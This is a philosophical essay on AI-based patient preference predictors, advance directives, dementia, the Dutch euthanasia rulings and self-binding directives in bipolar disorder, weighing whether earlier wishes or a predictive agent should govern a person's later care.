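Starke and Jox also worry that the general model underneath a P4, which has learned from many people's writing, may fall back on the most common view even if the patient held the opposite one. Joan's family would then read a common opinion worded the way Joan would have worded it. Marchegiani imagines a P4 that produces sentences such as "please just let me go", and points out that relatives may take them for the patient's wishes because they sound like something she would say.

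Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem. Builders can choose how many of the model's layers to retrain and how many times to run the patient's data through it, and these choices affect how far her records outweigh the original training. They say only experiments can show how well this would work.

Suppose 80 percent of people would refuse a certain treatment. An agent that always predicts refusal would be right about them but wrong about everyone else, and those are the people who most need a personal predictor. An average score would hide this, so researchers should report separate results for people with unusual views in their experiments. More training on Joan's records won't help if they contain nothing relevant to the question.

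### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani develops that last difficulty into a dilemma. A P4 is supposed to base its prediction on evidence about the individual patient, which for Marchegiani means the beliefs, values and commitments she has expressed, not just any fact about her. Either her records contain such evidence about the decision, or they do not.

If a person's messages do record what she would want, somebody can read them directly. Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralyzed if she survived. A month earlier, in a long exchange with a close friend about a right-to-die case, she wrote that she could think of nothing worse than paralysis, severe brain damage and life on a machine. A P4 trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message itself is better evidence. Training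 removes the information about whom she was writing to, when she wrote and whether she was joking, and nobody can reliably trace the P4's answer back to what she wrote.

If Alice's records contain nothing relevant, the P4 still produces an answer. It might be right by luck, or because of a correlation in the general model's training data. Perhaps people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, and Alice does both. The P4 would then be relying on the same kind of group statistics as the older predictor it was supposed to improve on, and her family could not tell from the answer that it was doing so.

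Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice spent most of her life in a church that considers withdrawing life support from paralyzed people a sin. Recently she told a friend that she had begun to doubt this, but kept repeating the church's view to her family because she feared their judgment. A P4 would probably reproduce the view that appears most often in her records. Giving extra weight to recent or private messages would not help, because both views appear in them.

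Marchegiani proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever, in place of the P4. Doctors type in a question, and the software searches the patient's records for passages close to it in meaning. It returns them word for word, with dates, sources and links, and sorts them into those for and against the treatment. Relatives and doctors then decide what the passages show. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A search through private messages might reveal an affair to the patient's family, so she suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. The tool can also miss relevant passages or leave the family without a clear answer, though she prefers an unclear answer to false certainty.

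### Evidence scattered across a life

Relevant evidence is either present or absent, but the dilemma also assumes that people can find any evidence that is present by reading particular passages. Some evidence may be too thinly spread for that. Suppose Joan never wrote about life support, but her messages over nine years show her turning down lifts home from the hospital, working on a sprained ankle and complaining whenever anyone did her shopping. No single message has much bearing on whether she would want a ventilator, but together they suggest that she hates depending on other people. Earp and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, writing that a P4 could infer the underlying structure of a person's preferences across many situations.

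These messages may not count as relevant evidence under Marchegiani's strict definition, because Joan never stated a commitment in them. But if they don't count, then an agent without relevant evidence can do more than guess from people in general, since this one would be drawing on Joan's own life. It would still need a generalization about people to infer from Joan's shopping whether she would accept a ventilator, and many fiercely independent people do accept one. Joan's sister and the retriever would need the same generalization. Marchegiani's sample results for Alice list "My faith is a big part of who I am" as a sign that she may have wanted treatment, and her registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have. Neither mentions life support, so the sorting depends on assumptions about believers and donors.

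The dilemma therefore does not cover every option, but the retriever still has an important advantage, because Alice's family can see the sentence about her faith and decide that it proves little, whereas a P4 might give them only a conclusion. Builders could combine the two methods by having the agent make a prediction and display the passages closest to the question, although those passages may not be what produced the prediction. They could also test whether Joan's nine years of messages make any difference by putting the same questions to a model that has only her age, sex and occupation, and checking whether the answers ever differ.

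### What the word "twin" leads people to expect

Someone who authorizes an agent also needs an accurate idea of what it is. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, argue that the popular name "digital twin" misleads people about these systems. In engineering, a digital twin is a virtual model of a physical system, kept up to date by a continuous stream of data. A car's dashboard display qualifies because sensors update it, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however precise it is. Joan's agent is more like the static model unless somebody keeps giving it new data. Engineers do not confuse a turbine with its model, but one company claims that its product preserves a customer's "essence". Scholars use the metaphor too, and Earp and colleagues have called the P4 a digital psychological twin.

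Annoni and colleagues distinguish three readings of the metaphor, which they call behaviorist, representational and phenomenal, and argue that current systems satisfy none of them. The behaviorist reading, the most basic, requires only answers that Joan, or people who know her, would recognize as plausibly hers in style and content. It does not require the exact answer she would give in a particular situation, which in most cases nobody could verify. Plausible answers may be good enough for a chatbot that greets customers at the bakery. When the question is whether to withdraw a ventilator, her exact answer matters, and even a system that qualified as a "twin" in this sense might get it wrong.

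This affects consent because people consent to a thing as they understand it. If Joan signs because she believes the agent is a copy of her judgment, it is doubtful that she has agreed to let her doctors consult a program that estimates her answers from old messages. The consent form should describe the agent as such a program and include the date of its latest data and its error rate on medical questions.

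### Helping people record their own choices

If a treatment decision has a person's authority only when she makes it herself, one sensible use of AI is to help more people make such decisions in advance, as Funer and Hempeler recommend. They accept that predictors may be valuable when a patient has left no instructions, but they want equal effort devoted to making such cases rarer.

The DiAD app already simulates future states of health so that users can consider what quality of life they would accept and record their preferences. A language model could rewrite medical information at a level the user understands, or describe what might follow from a treatment she chooses. Predictions can also help her decide. One proposed algorithm would tell a user what percentage of people like her would want resuscitation if their chance of leaving the hospital alive were above 30 percent. She could then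 agree or disagree, and so make the decision herself.

Results so far are mixed. A review of American planning apps found them limited in quality and scope, and Funer and Hempeler concede that technology alone cannot overcome the taboo on talking about death. They also warn that a conversational program may nudge users toward particular choices or give them invented information. Joan might sign wishes that a chatbot suggested, but she can notice this and object while she has capacity. She can do neither if her doctors request a prediction after she has lost capacity.

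### Permission to rely on a prediction

Many people who never write instructions might still want a predictor to advise their doctors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people about predictors, carried out before anyone had proposed the P4. Of those surveyed, 78.9 percent would want a predictor to be part of the process if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent would not. A hospital cannot treat this majority as permission to use a predictor for everybody. If nobody asked a patient, the survey shows only that she would probably have agreed, which is still hypothetical consent.

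Earp and colleagues argued in 2024 that if people can accept or decline a P4 in advance, using it becomes an instance of self-determination. Critics can grant this, because agreeing is something the patient does, but her permission to rely on predictions does not make each prediction her decision. Similarly, if Joan sends an employee to buy flour, his purchase binds her because she sent him, even though he chose the flour and need not resemble her. Joan may have a good reason to give authority to an agent that imitates her faithfully, but its authority comes from her giving it.

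The difference between a decision and a prediction affects what doctors should do. Suppose the agent predicts that Joan would refuse a ventilator, and her sister shows convincingly that this would be out of character. If Joan had signed a refusal, her sister's evidence would have little force, because capable people are free to act out of character. But if the doctors have only a prediction, the evidence suggests that the prediction is mistaken, and they should give it weight unless Joan told them to follow the agent regardless. They should also record that Joan had allowed them to consult the agent and that it predicted a refusal, not that she refused.

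## The view that the present person has the last word

Joan, a hypothetical 80-year-old with moderate dementia, lives in a care home and has just caught pneumonia. She kneads dough in the home's kitchen most mornings and looks forward to her sister's visits. Her agent, built from messages she wrote in her fifties, predicts that she would refuse antibiotics because she would rather die than depend on other people like this. But she swallows the tablets whenever a nurse offers them. On the view that the present person has the last word, the nurse should keep offering them, because Joan as she is now takes precedence over any authority she gave the agent.

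### Dresser on present interests

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser has defended a version of this view since 1986. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her argument, a surrogate decides how the patient's life should go from now on, and no treatment can change the past. It may be sad that some of Joan's earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but that is no reason to act on them today. The surrogate should consider Joan's present interests, such as what she enjoys, what hurts her, and what she would gain by living longer.

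Dresser would keep advance directives but limit them. Her *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), a reply to Dworkin's discussion of Margo, argued that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Her *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) bases such limits on the shortcomings of deciding in advance and on the duty to protect people with disabilities. One shortcoming is that a healthy person doesn't know what living with dementia will be like for her, or what treatments will exist by then. Walsh, in *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives*, observes that clinicians already tend to favor the preferences patients express after the disease sets in, while most philosophers writing on the subject favor the earlier ones.

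Dworkin can reply with his distinction between experiential and critical interests. Joan's enjoyment of a morning's baking is an experiential interest, but her wish not to end her life dependent on others is a critical one, and her doctors can still satisfy it. Dresser doubts that the distinction is that clear, since many people take life one day at a time and could not separate their projects from their pleasures. That seems true of many people, but less true of someone who spent thirty years building two bakeries.

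The argument about ignorance also has limits. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, point out that people can learn a lot about dementia from watching relatives who have it. They add that some people fear the loss of their minds more than suffering, and being told they might be happy would not reassure them. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh writes that, for him, ending up happy in front of the Teletubbies would be the culmination of the horror.

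### Jaworska on the capacity to value

Dworkin defines autonomy as the ability to act on preferences and convictions that are really one's own and that express one's character. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska noticed that this definition combines two abilities, holding values and putting them into practice, and that Alzheimer's disease can destroy the second before the first. A patient in the middle stages may still believe that helping others is good but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks such a patient's values are enough to give her a say, and that her surrogate's job includes helping her act on them.

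Carter lists three marks that Jaworska uses to distinguish valuing something from merely wanting it. A person who values something thinks she is right to value it, her sense of her own worth depends partly on it, and she thinks it matters whether or not she experiences it. If Joan just wants a biscuit, that is a mere desire. But if she also insists that the other residents should have decent bread, feels ashamed when a loaf fails to rise, and cares that they are fed even on days when she stays in her room, then she values something that living longer would serve.

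Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, uses this idea against both parts of Dworkin's argument. If Joan can still value things, she can still form critical interests, so her earlier interests do not settle what is good for her. She also keeps the part of autonomy that matters most, so respecting her autonomy does not mean obeying only her earlier self.

Carter suggests that Dworkin could reply that only genuine values count, and that a value is genuine only if it comes from someone able to assess her life as a whole. A person on a powerful hallucinogen may express values that conflict with everything she cared about before, and nobody would hold her to them afterward. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the drug wears off and its user can then disown what she said, whereas Joan will not recover, so her doctors will never have to answer to a recovered Joan.

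Jaworska's test excludes some patients. It is hard to tell from Firlik's description whether Margo valued her painting or only enjoyed it. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposes a less demanding test, on which respect for autonomy protects anyone who can still control her experiences by making choices. By that standard, taking the tablets is already an exercise of Joan's will that deserves protection. A defender of Dworkin can answer that living by one's values has a moral importance that getting one's way does not.

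### Carter on settled dispositions

Carter would replace the orthodox order of standards with a single principle: surrogates should determine what the patient would authentically prefer, given her present settled dispositions as well as her past decisions. Following the philosopher John Christman, Carter counts a preference as authentic if the person would not deeply repudiate it after reflecting on it in various circumstances. The reflection can be hypothetical, but Christman required that the person be capable of it. Carter drops this condition and lets a surrogate reflect on the patient's behalf.

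The result depends on which version of the person the surrogate imagines reflecting. Margo before her illness would repudiate her present contentment, since she signed a directive against it. Carter instead imagines Margo as she is now, with only the ability to reflect added. Her dementia is permanent, so Carter sees no point in asking what she would think without it. This Margo has been content every day and would probably find the directive alien, so her doctors should give her simple, painless, life-saving treatment. The method gives the opposite answer for Dworkin's delirious Jehovah's Witness, because his delirium will pass and he would then probably repudiate his plea for blood.

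Dworkin can object that adding the ability to reflect might bring back Margo's old concern about the shape of her life. Carter grants that this is conceivable but replies that surrogates should go by the evidence, and that Margo shows no sign of such a concern. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because she cannot worry about living with dementia if the disease keeps her from understanding that she has it.

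Den Hartogh makes a similar objection with the biblical story of Saul, who persecuted Christians until he converted and became the apostle Paul. Paul had revoked Saul's values, so they no longer determined what was good for him. A person with dementia has not revoked her old values, which den Hartogh writes "have only disappeared beyond the horizon". Carter has to accept that permanently losing the ability to hold a value can end its authority just as a change of mind would, and Dworkin has to deny this.

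### Whether the earlier self is someone else

All of this assumes that the woman who built the bakeries and the woman in the care home are the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity gives a reason to doubt that. He described direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or a desire. When enough of these hold, two stages of a life are strongly connected, and overlapping chains of strong connections make up psychological continuity. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, give the example of Jenny, who at 35 barely remembers being 12 but vividly remembers being 18, when she still remembered being 12 clearly.

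If a person's survival consists in such links, a person may not survive severe dementia. The woman in the care home would then be somebody new, and the earlier Joan would have no more right than a stranger to refuse antibiotics for her. As Gligorov and Vitrano note, nobody can make a promise that binds someone else. The agent would lose its standing too, because it would be imitating one person to decide for another.

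Dworkin thought that identity survives dementia. Wijsbek and Nys accept that a patient with severe dementia is no longer the same person, and perhaps not a person at all, but say she is still the same human being, the one she was worried about when she wrote her directive. Others argue that an earlier self could have authority even over someone new. Persad (2019), in *Advance directives, personal identity, and the body*, derives that authority from the rights people have over their own bodies after death. Jecker (2016), in *Advance Care Planning*, points to the special relationship between a person and her successor, who, unlike a stranger, has the same body, home, friends and bank account.

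The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock reply that identity requires very little psychological continuity. Nearly every conscious patient therefore still counts as the person who signed the directive, and the directive holds. They set the threshold this low partly because a higher one would cast doubt on the contracts, marriages and property of anyone who had changed a great deal. If damage leaves a patient below even this threshold, they argue, the patient is no longer a person, and the directive still holds because the earlier self has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to the body and mind that remain.

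One objection is that any such threshold is arbitrary, because psychological connections weaken by degrees and no particular point marks where one person ends and another begins. The social disruption of voiding contracts is a good reason for the law to treat Joan as the owner of her bakeries, but it doesn't help her doctors decide how much her old wishes should count against her present ones. Buchanan and Brock compare their threshold to the one for maturity, which is also a matter of degree. A threshold for maturity saves judges from examining every teenager, but Gligorov and Vitrano argue that theirs saves no work, because applying it requires the same facts as judging how much a patient has changed.

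They propose to set identity aside and ask how far the patient still holds the values that led to her directive. Margo would remain the same person in law, but her directive would lapse because she no longer cares about the independence it was meant to protect. This proposal also needs a cutoff, and "a significant shift" in core values is imprecise. But it lets doctors consider degrees of change, which a yes-or-no question about identity does not.

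### A capable refusal and an incapable one

If Joan is still capable and tells a surgeon that she will have the knee operation after all, then under every view discussed so far she has the last word. Dworkin accepted this, and Dresser, Jaworska and Carter have no reason to disagree. Her decision stands even if the agent predicts a refusal or accepting is out of character for her. She doesn't have to show that her change of mind is wise or will last. Self-binding directives raise a separate problem, because the person who signs one asks others to override her later refusal.

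The views differ on whether to give Joan antibiotics at 80, when she cannot weigh the decision but her conduct contradicts the agent. Dresser would give them because Joan enjoys her life, and Carter because her enjoyment is settled and the treatment is harmless. Jaworska would give them if Joan values baking for the other residents. Dworkin would have her doctors withhold them if she had signed a directive refusing antibiotics in these circumstances.

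If the doctors have only the agent's prediction that Joan would refuse, Dworkin has much less reason to side with the prediction, unless Joan, while capable, told them to follow the agent even if she later seemed happy.

### The Dutch rulings of 2020

Dutch courts have had to decide a case in which a patient's earlier wishes and present behavior seemed to conflict. The patient was a 74-year-old woman whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and when doctors diagnosed Mrs. Cornel with Alzheimer's disease in 2012, she signed a request for euthanasia. She wanted it once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still "passably conscious". In 2015 she changed the request to say that she wanted euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". At the time, the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm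 such a request before a doctor acted on it.

Mrs. Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016. At night she walked the corridors banging on doors, looking for her husband, and she told the staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician Marinou Arends asked Mrs. Cornel whether she should help her die, Mrs. Cornel looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times in all, and Mrs. Cornel never said yes. Two independent doctors, the staff and the family agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her request were met. Arends then put a sedative in her coffee without telling her why. Mrs. Cornel half rose during the final injections, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anesthetist later agreed.

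*Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* reports that five bodies ruled on the case over four years. Prosecutors charged Arends with murder, and a district court acquitted her. The Procurator General asked the Supreme Court to clarify the law because the prevailing opinion among doctors seemed stricter than the statute, which left them unsure what they were allowed to do (Supreme Court of the Netherlands, *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*). In April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal and threw out a disciplinary board's reprimand of Arends (Dutch News, *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient*, 2020).

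The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a doctor may perform euthanasia based on a patient's earlier written request when advanced dementia has left her unable to express her will. The request must specifically cover that situation. To interpret it, the doctor may consider both its wording and other circumstances that reveal what she intended. The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, and dementia alone can cause such suffering. The doctor should consult two independent colleagues instead of the usual one, and may give a sedative beforehand if the patient might behave unpredictably.

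The patient's present words and behavior still bar euthanasia, but only if they show that her condition is not the one she described in her request. The court treats a patient's "no" as evidence about whether the request applies, not as a veto, so the ruling is closer to Dworkin than to Dresser. But the requirement of unbearable suffering rules out euthanasia for anyone as contented as Margo, whose imagined directive refused treatment and did not ask a doctor to end her life. Mrs. Cornel was miserable much of the time, so her case is a less severe test of Dworkin's view than Margo's.

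A distilled agent could have caused trouble here because of the phrase "when I deem the time is right". Asked on the morning of her death, the agent might well have answered, in Mrs. Cornel's manner, that the time had come. That answer could have looked like the missing confirmation, but it would only have been a guess at a judgment she had reserved for herself. Nothing in the ruling lets a prediction replace the written request. Doctors might try to use a prediction to interpret an unclear request, since the court allows them to look beyond the wording, but the patient's letters and her family's memories would be more direct evidence of what she meant.

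The committees that review every reported case of euthanasia changed their code after the rulings. Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018* states that a doctor may treat the written directive as the request once the patient can no longer express her will. Few doctors have done so. In 2024, doctors reported 427 cases of euthanasia for dementia and relied on an earlier written request in only six, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Members of one party asked why the number was so low when so many people had signed such requests. In 2025, the committees assessed eleven cases that relied on an earlier written request, and doctors reported 10,341 cases of euthanasia for all conditions, according to Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's *Jaarverslag 2025*.

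Belgium is having the same argument about advance requests for euthanasia in dementia, which the government has agreed to allow. A person could, for example, ask in advance for euthanasia once they no longer recognize their children. The Brussels Times' *Belgian Christian Democrats ignite debate on euthenasia in advanced dementia cases* reported in October 2026 that the Christian Democrats want doctors to stop at any sign of resistance, even if the patient's condition matches the request. Their coalition partner Vooruit wants people to be confident that doctors will respect their written requests. A geriatrician cited surveys in which 80 percent of doctors said they would not perform euthanasia on a patient who appeared to refuse it.

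### When values drift unnoticed

Everybody involved knew that Mrs. Cornel had lost capacity, but a healthy person's values can change so slowly that nobody notices. Suppose Joan, at 52, authorizes her agent to sign leases because she wants to open more bakeries. By 60 she has twice put off expanding, closes the shops at two o'clock and spends her afternoons with her sister. If anyone asked in passing, she would still say that the business comes first. The agent then signs a lease on a third bakery, as she authorized it to do.

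Joan is capable and has revoked nothing, so none of the arguments about dementia quite fits. Dworkin holds that an earlier decision stands until the person changes her mind while capable, and it is unclear whether Joan has. Dresser's appeal to present interests would favor canceling the lease, but nobody else should override a capable woman's instructions because of how she spends her afternoons. Gligorov and Vitrano's measure of similarity would show that Joan changed over the eight years, but she changed so little from month to month that there was no obvious day to ask her about it.

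People have always drifted like this, but a person who makes her own decisions has regular chances to notice. If the landlord had brought the lease to Joan, she might have felt reluctant to sign and realized that she no longer wanted a third shop. An agent that signs for her takes away that chance, and the more reliably it follows her old values, the less often anything prompts her to reconsider them.

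But Joan's recent conduct may not show what she now values. She may only be tired, or may have slipped into a routine she would regret if someone described it to her. Jecker discusses the philosopher Brian Hedden's example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favorite theory several times a day. On the analysis Jecker considers, Frank's fault is that he has no reason for changing, not that he contradicts his earlier view. Joan may or may not have a good reason for wanting a smaller life. Only she can decide whether she does, and someone first has to show her that the question has come up.

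### An agent that can argue

Unlike a fixed written directive, an agent can respond to objections. If Joan's sister says that Joan seems happy in the care home, the agent may answer that Joan at 55 would have found that happiness the saddest part of all. It can keep arguing indefinitely in Joan's own turns of phrase, while Joan, who now has dementia, cannot argue back.

These answers all come from the same old messages, so none of them adds evidence about what Joan wants now, and ten eloquent replies should count for no more than one. Her sister and doctors may find that hard to remember during a conversation, particularly if the agent sounds like the Joan they miss.

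An agent's ability to give reasons could also be useful. Carter wants directives to record the reasons for each instruction so that surrogates can check whether those reasons still hold. In one of Carter's examples, Margo has refused resuscitation because she does not want to live with dementia, and also because it is violent and unlikely to work on someone frail. Her present contentment undermines the first reason but not the second, so her doctors should still not resuscitate her. An agent could give reasons for decisions that Joan never explained. But unlike a signed directive, a language model can nearly always produce another reason after someone has answered the old ones. If Joan's sister persuades the doctors that Joan no longer minds being dependent, the agent may next bring up Joan's dislike of tablets or the cost of the care home.

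On Carter's account, a person is free if she is not exposed to another's arbitrary will, and people who decide for her respect her freedom only if they follow her own understanding of her interests. An agent that keeps finding arguments for a conclusion Joan reached decades ago may violate that freedom, especially if a company has tuned it to be persuasive. Her doctors could limit the agent to stating its prediction once, along with any reasons she recorded while capable, and could ask someone who sees her every day to speak for her as she is now.

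While Joan is capable, she can argue back, and she may sometimes want the agent to remind her of what she used to care about. She should be able to treat its arguments as she would a friend's, and to switch it off without answering them. Such reminders could also help with drift. Before signing the lease, the agent could show her what she wrote at 52 about expansion, alongside the two occasions when she put it off, and ask which she stands by. It should ask neutrally, because a system built to reproduce her old values may describe the change as a lapse.

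## The view that people may bind their future selves, and who would judge a withdrawal

Joan might want more from her agent than a neutral reminder of what she used to care about. Suppose that at 52 she decides to give her two bakeries to her staff on her 65th birthday. She has seen other owners make such plans and drop them once they grew used to the money, and she expects to do the same. So she tells the agent to sign the transfer that day and to ignore her if she objects. When she turns 65, she is healthy and clear-headed, and she tells the agent not to sign.

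Dworkin gave past decisions great weight, but even he would let a capable woman change her mind. Anyone who thinks the agent should sign anyway has to explain how Joan, at 52, could take away her own power to change her mind at 65.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." In middle age he asks her to revoke the document.

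Most people believe that someone who has received a promise can always release the person who made it. Parfit compares this to military authority. A general may order his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order, but if he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Clouded judgment is an exception. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes need not give in when you beg for one, because addiction is affecting what you say.

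The Russian's judgment is unimpaired. His wife can consider herself still bound by her promise only if she made it to someone who no longer exists, as people feel bound by a promise to a dead friend to help his children. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural when the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves have weakened, and the wife may feel that the young man she married is gone.

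Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the story breaks one of Parfit's own principles. If the middle-aged man is a separate self who can't release the wife, then the young man had no right to give away that separate self's land. He could sign away only what his present self would inherit, and that self no longer exists when the estates arrive. Beck adds that the wife has probably changed as much as her husband over twenty years, so her promise should have weakened too.

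Joan's plan has the same problem. If the woman of 65 is a different person, the woman of 52 was deciding what happens to someone else's bakeries. If she is the same person, she can cancel her own order, as the general can. Joan could avoid this problem by making a binding promise to her staff, because only they could release her from it. But then her staff would have a claim on her, and her younger self would still have no special power over her older self.

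Beck's point about the wife does not apply to an agent whose data nobody updates. A wife might soften over twenty years, or notice that the peasants had left. The agent would refuse Joan at 65 for the reasons she gave at 52, even if most of the staff she had in mind had since retired. It would therefore enforce her old wishes more reliably than any spouse, but be worse at judging whether they still make sense.

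### Directives for episodes of illness

Mental illness is a better case for self-binding, because the person who resists treatment is often unable to decide about it and usually recovers. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has been admitted to hospital about twenty times. During one manic episode, people stripped his flat of everything, including the bed, and took his car. At the start of an episode he refuses treatment and seems in control, so doctors wait until he is much worse. Although he hates compulsory treatment, when he is well he asks them to treat him by force at the first signs of an episode, which in his case include fast speech and "bible-bashing".

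A self-binding directive would record that request. Gergel and Owen would have it take effect once P has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, and they cite a study in which 97 percent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. That figure is of limited help to P because it describes people already ill enough to be admitted, and he wants doctors to step in before that.

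*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey of what patients think. A British charity emailed a questionnaire to its mailing list of 20,134 people, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed it. Of these, 719 (77 percent) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 were neutral and 90 were against. The researchers analyzed the written reasons of 565 respondents, of whom 463 (82 percent) were in favor, 37 ambivalent and 65 opposed. Among the supporters, 411 said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "I give mental health staff permission to section me if needed," using the British term for compulsory detention.

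Opponents gave different accounts of the same episodes. Twenty-six of the 65 said their thinking when unwell was still valid, and one described mania as a happy and productive time when they made progress in life. About half worried about practical problems, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the document.

The figures probably overstate support somewhat. The response rate, including carers, was 5.61 percent, and the question opened by telling people that some thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. Neutral respondents were also much less likely to give reasons, which partly explains why support was higher among those who did. *Why have I not been told about this?* (2019), an earlier analysis of the survey, found that people who trusted mental health services were more interested in self-binding, and people who trust a charity's survey may well trust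 services too. Still, a large majority of those who answered wanted an option that most legal systems do not give them.

Academic opinion is more evenly divided. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 articles and counted how many gave each reason for or against the directives. The most common reason in favor, in 38 articles, was that directives promote patients' autonomy, and the most common reason against, in 26, was that they diminish it. Another reason in favor, in 24 articles, was better wellbeing or less harm. Other reasons against were problems of implementation, in 21 articles, and the difficulties of assessing capacity and of saying which of a person's selves should prevail, in 18 each. The counts don't establish which side is right, and only seven of the articles offered empirical evidence.

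Stephenson and her colleagues think the two main camps may mean different things by autonomy. Doctors who override P's refusal take away his freedom to do what he wants today, but they also help him live by his longer-term plans. The reviewers suggest that someone considering a directive should ask which of these matters more to them. P has answered that question, and it would be odd to tell him that respecting his autonomy requires ignoring his answer.

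*Ulysses looks back* (Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues, February 2026) is the first case report of such a directive in use. It describes "Jessica", a mother in her fifties with bipolar disorder. While well, she insisted that professionals "need to follow the plan I wrote when I was well". When she became manic, she rejected the plan and said she had written it while depressed. That was partly true, because a bout of depression had interrupted the drafting, but the document included a psychiatrist's assessment of her capacity and her own note that her thinking had cleared. The clinicians detained her. Almost a year later, after she had recovered, she endorsed the directive again and asked only for changes to details, such as calling the police to an assessment only if necessary.

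Jessica's case shows that self-binding can work roughly as its supporters hope, though the researchers chose it because it illustrated the process clearly. It also shows how easily a directive goes unread. At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, and only two used her directive, both from a team that had taken part in the project. P's agent could help by sending his directive to the clinic if it noticed his late-night messages speeding up, and a doctor there could then examine him.

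### Binding someone who is still capable

Stephenson and colleagues' review distinguishes directives that override only the refusals of people who lack capacity from directives that also override the refusals of people who have it. The second kind is much harder to defend. Critics compare it to a contract selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought void because it destroys the freedom that gives contracts their force.

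*Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) defends these contracts for patients who have relapsed before and are now "spiralling" toward another relapse. Such patients often still pass a test of competence, so doctors must accept their refusal of treatment until the relapse has harmed them. Standing and Lawlor argue that competence comes in degrees and that the patient was more competent when she signed. Doctors could therefore require a higher level of competence to cancel a contract than to refuse treatment without one.

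They also compare the patient to a man walking onto a damaged bridge. A stranger may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. The contract likewise lets doctors treat the patient until they can tell whether she has really changed her mind, and she can cancel it once the danger has passed.

Joan at 65 is not spiralling, and no recovery will return her to her views at 52, so the argument would at most justify a delay. At 52, she could have told the agent that if she ever canceled the gift, it should wait a month, ask her again and then obey. This would protect her from a bad week or a flattering offer for the shops, but not from a lasting change of values. The best arguments for self-binding support preventing a person from withdrawing authority at a particular moment, but not forever.

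### Whether later endorsement decides

Jessica was glad afterward, but she might not have been. Hallich (2024), in *Ulysses revisited*, argues that whether the doctors were right to treat her depends on whether she consents to it in retrospect. If she doesn't, they acted with justification and still did wrong. In his view, a self-binding directive authorizes doctors to treat the patient and protects them from blame if they do, but it does not oblige them to. Hallich concludes that such directives bind no one morally and that the law should not make them binding.

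This explains why a directive seems to carry some authority even though a doctor might reasonably hesitate to follow it. The explanation is less useful to a doctor who has to decide now, because the patient will not judge the decision for months. The doctor can only estimate that judgment, and the directive is probably the best evidence available, along with the patient's reactions to earlier treatment. Later approval is also an imperfect test. Jessica's case report notes that patients' later views of coercion vary with country, circumstances and how well they are functioning, and a patient may approve partly because she has to live with what happened.

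If a distilled agent overrides Joan at 65 because it predicts that she will thank it at 70, the test becomes circular, because the prediction relies on data from the younger Joan, whose authority is in question. She may also never thank it. Parfit's Russian does not recover his ideals, so on Hallich's test his wife would wrong him by keeping her promise. Hallich limits his argument to temporary losses of competence and treats directives about dementia differently.

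### What the law counts as a withdrawal

A person who says "stop" may be incapable, confused or frightened, or may have changed their mind, and the law needs a way to tell which. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets a person withdraw an advance refusal of treatment at any time while they have the capacity to do so. The withdrawal need not be in writing, even though a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed. Joan could therefore cancel such a refusal by speaking, provided she still had capacity at the time.

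The Act also treats conduct as a kind of withdrawal. Under section 25, an advance decision is not valid if its author "has done anything else clearly inconsistent with" it still being their fixed decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness. Courts had reasoned similarly before the Act. *Questioning the validity of an advanced decision to refuse treatment* reports a 2003 case in which the High Court held that a Witness's long-standing refusal of blood products no longer applied.

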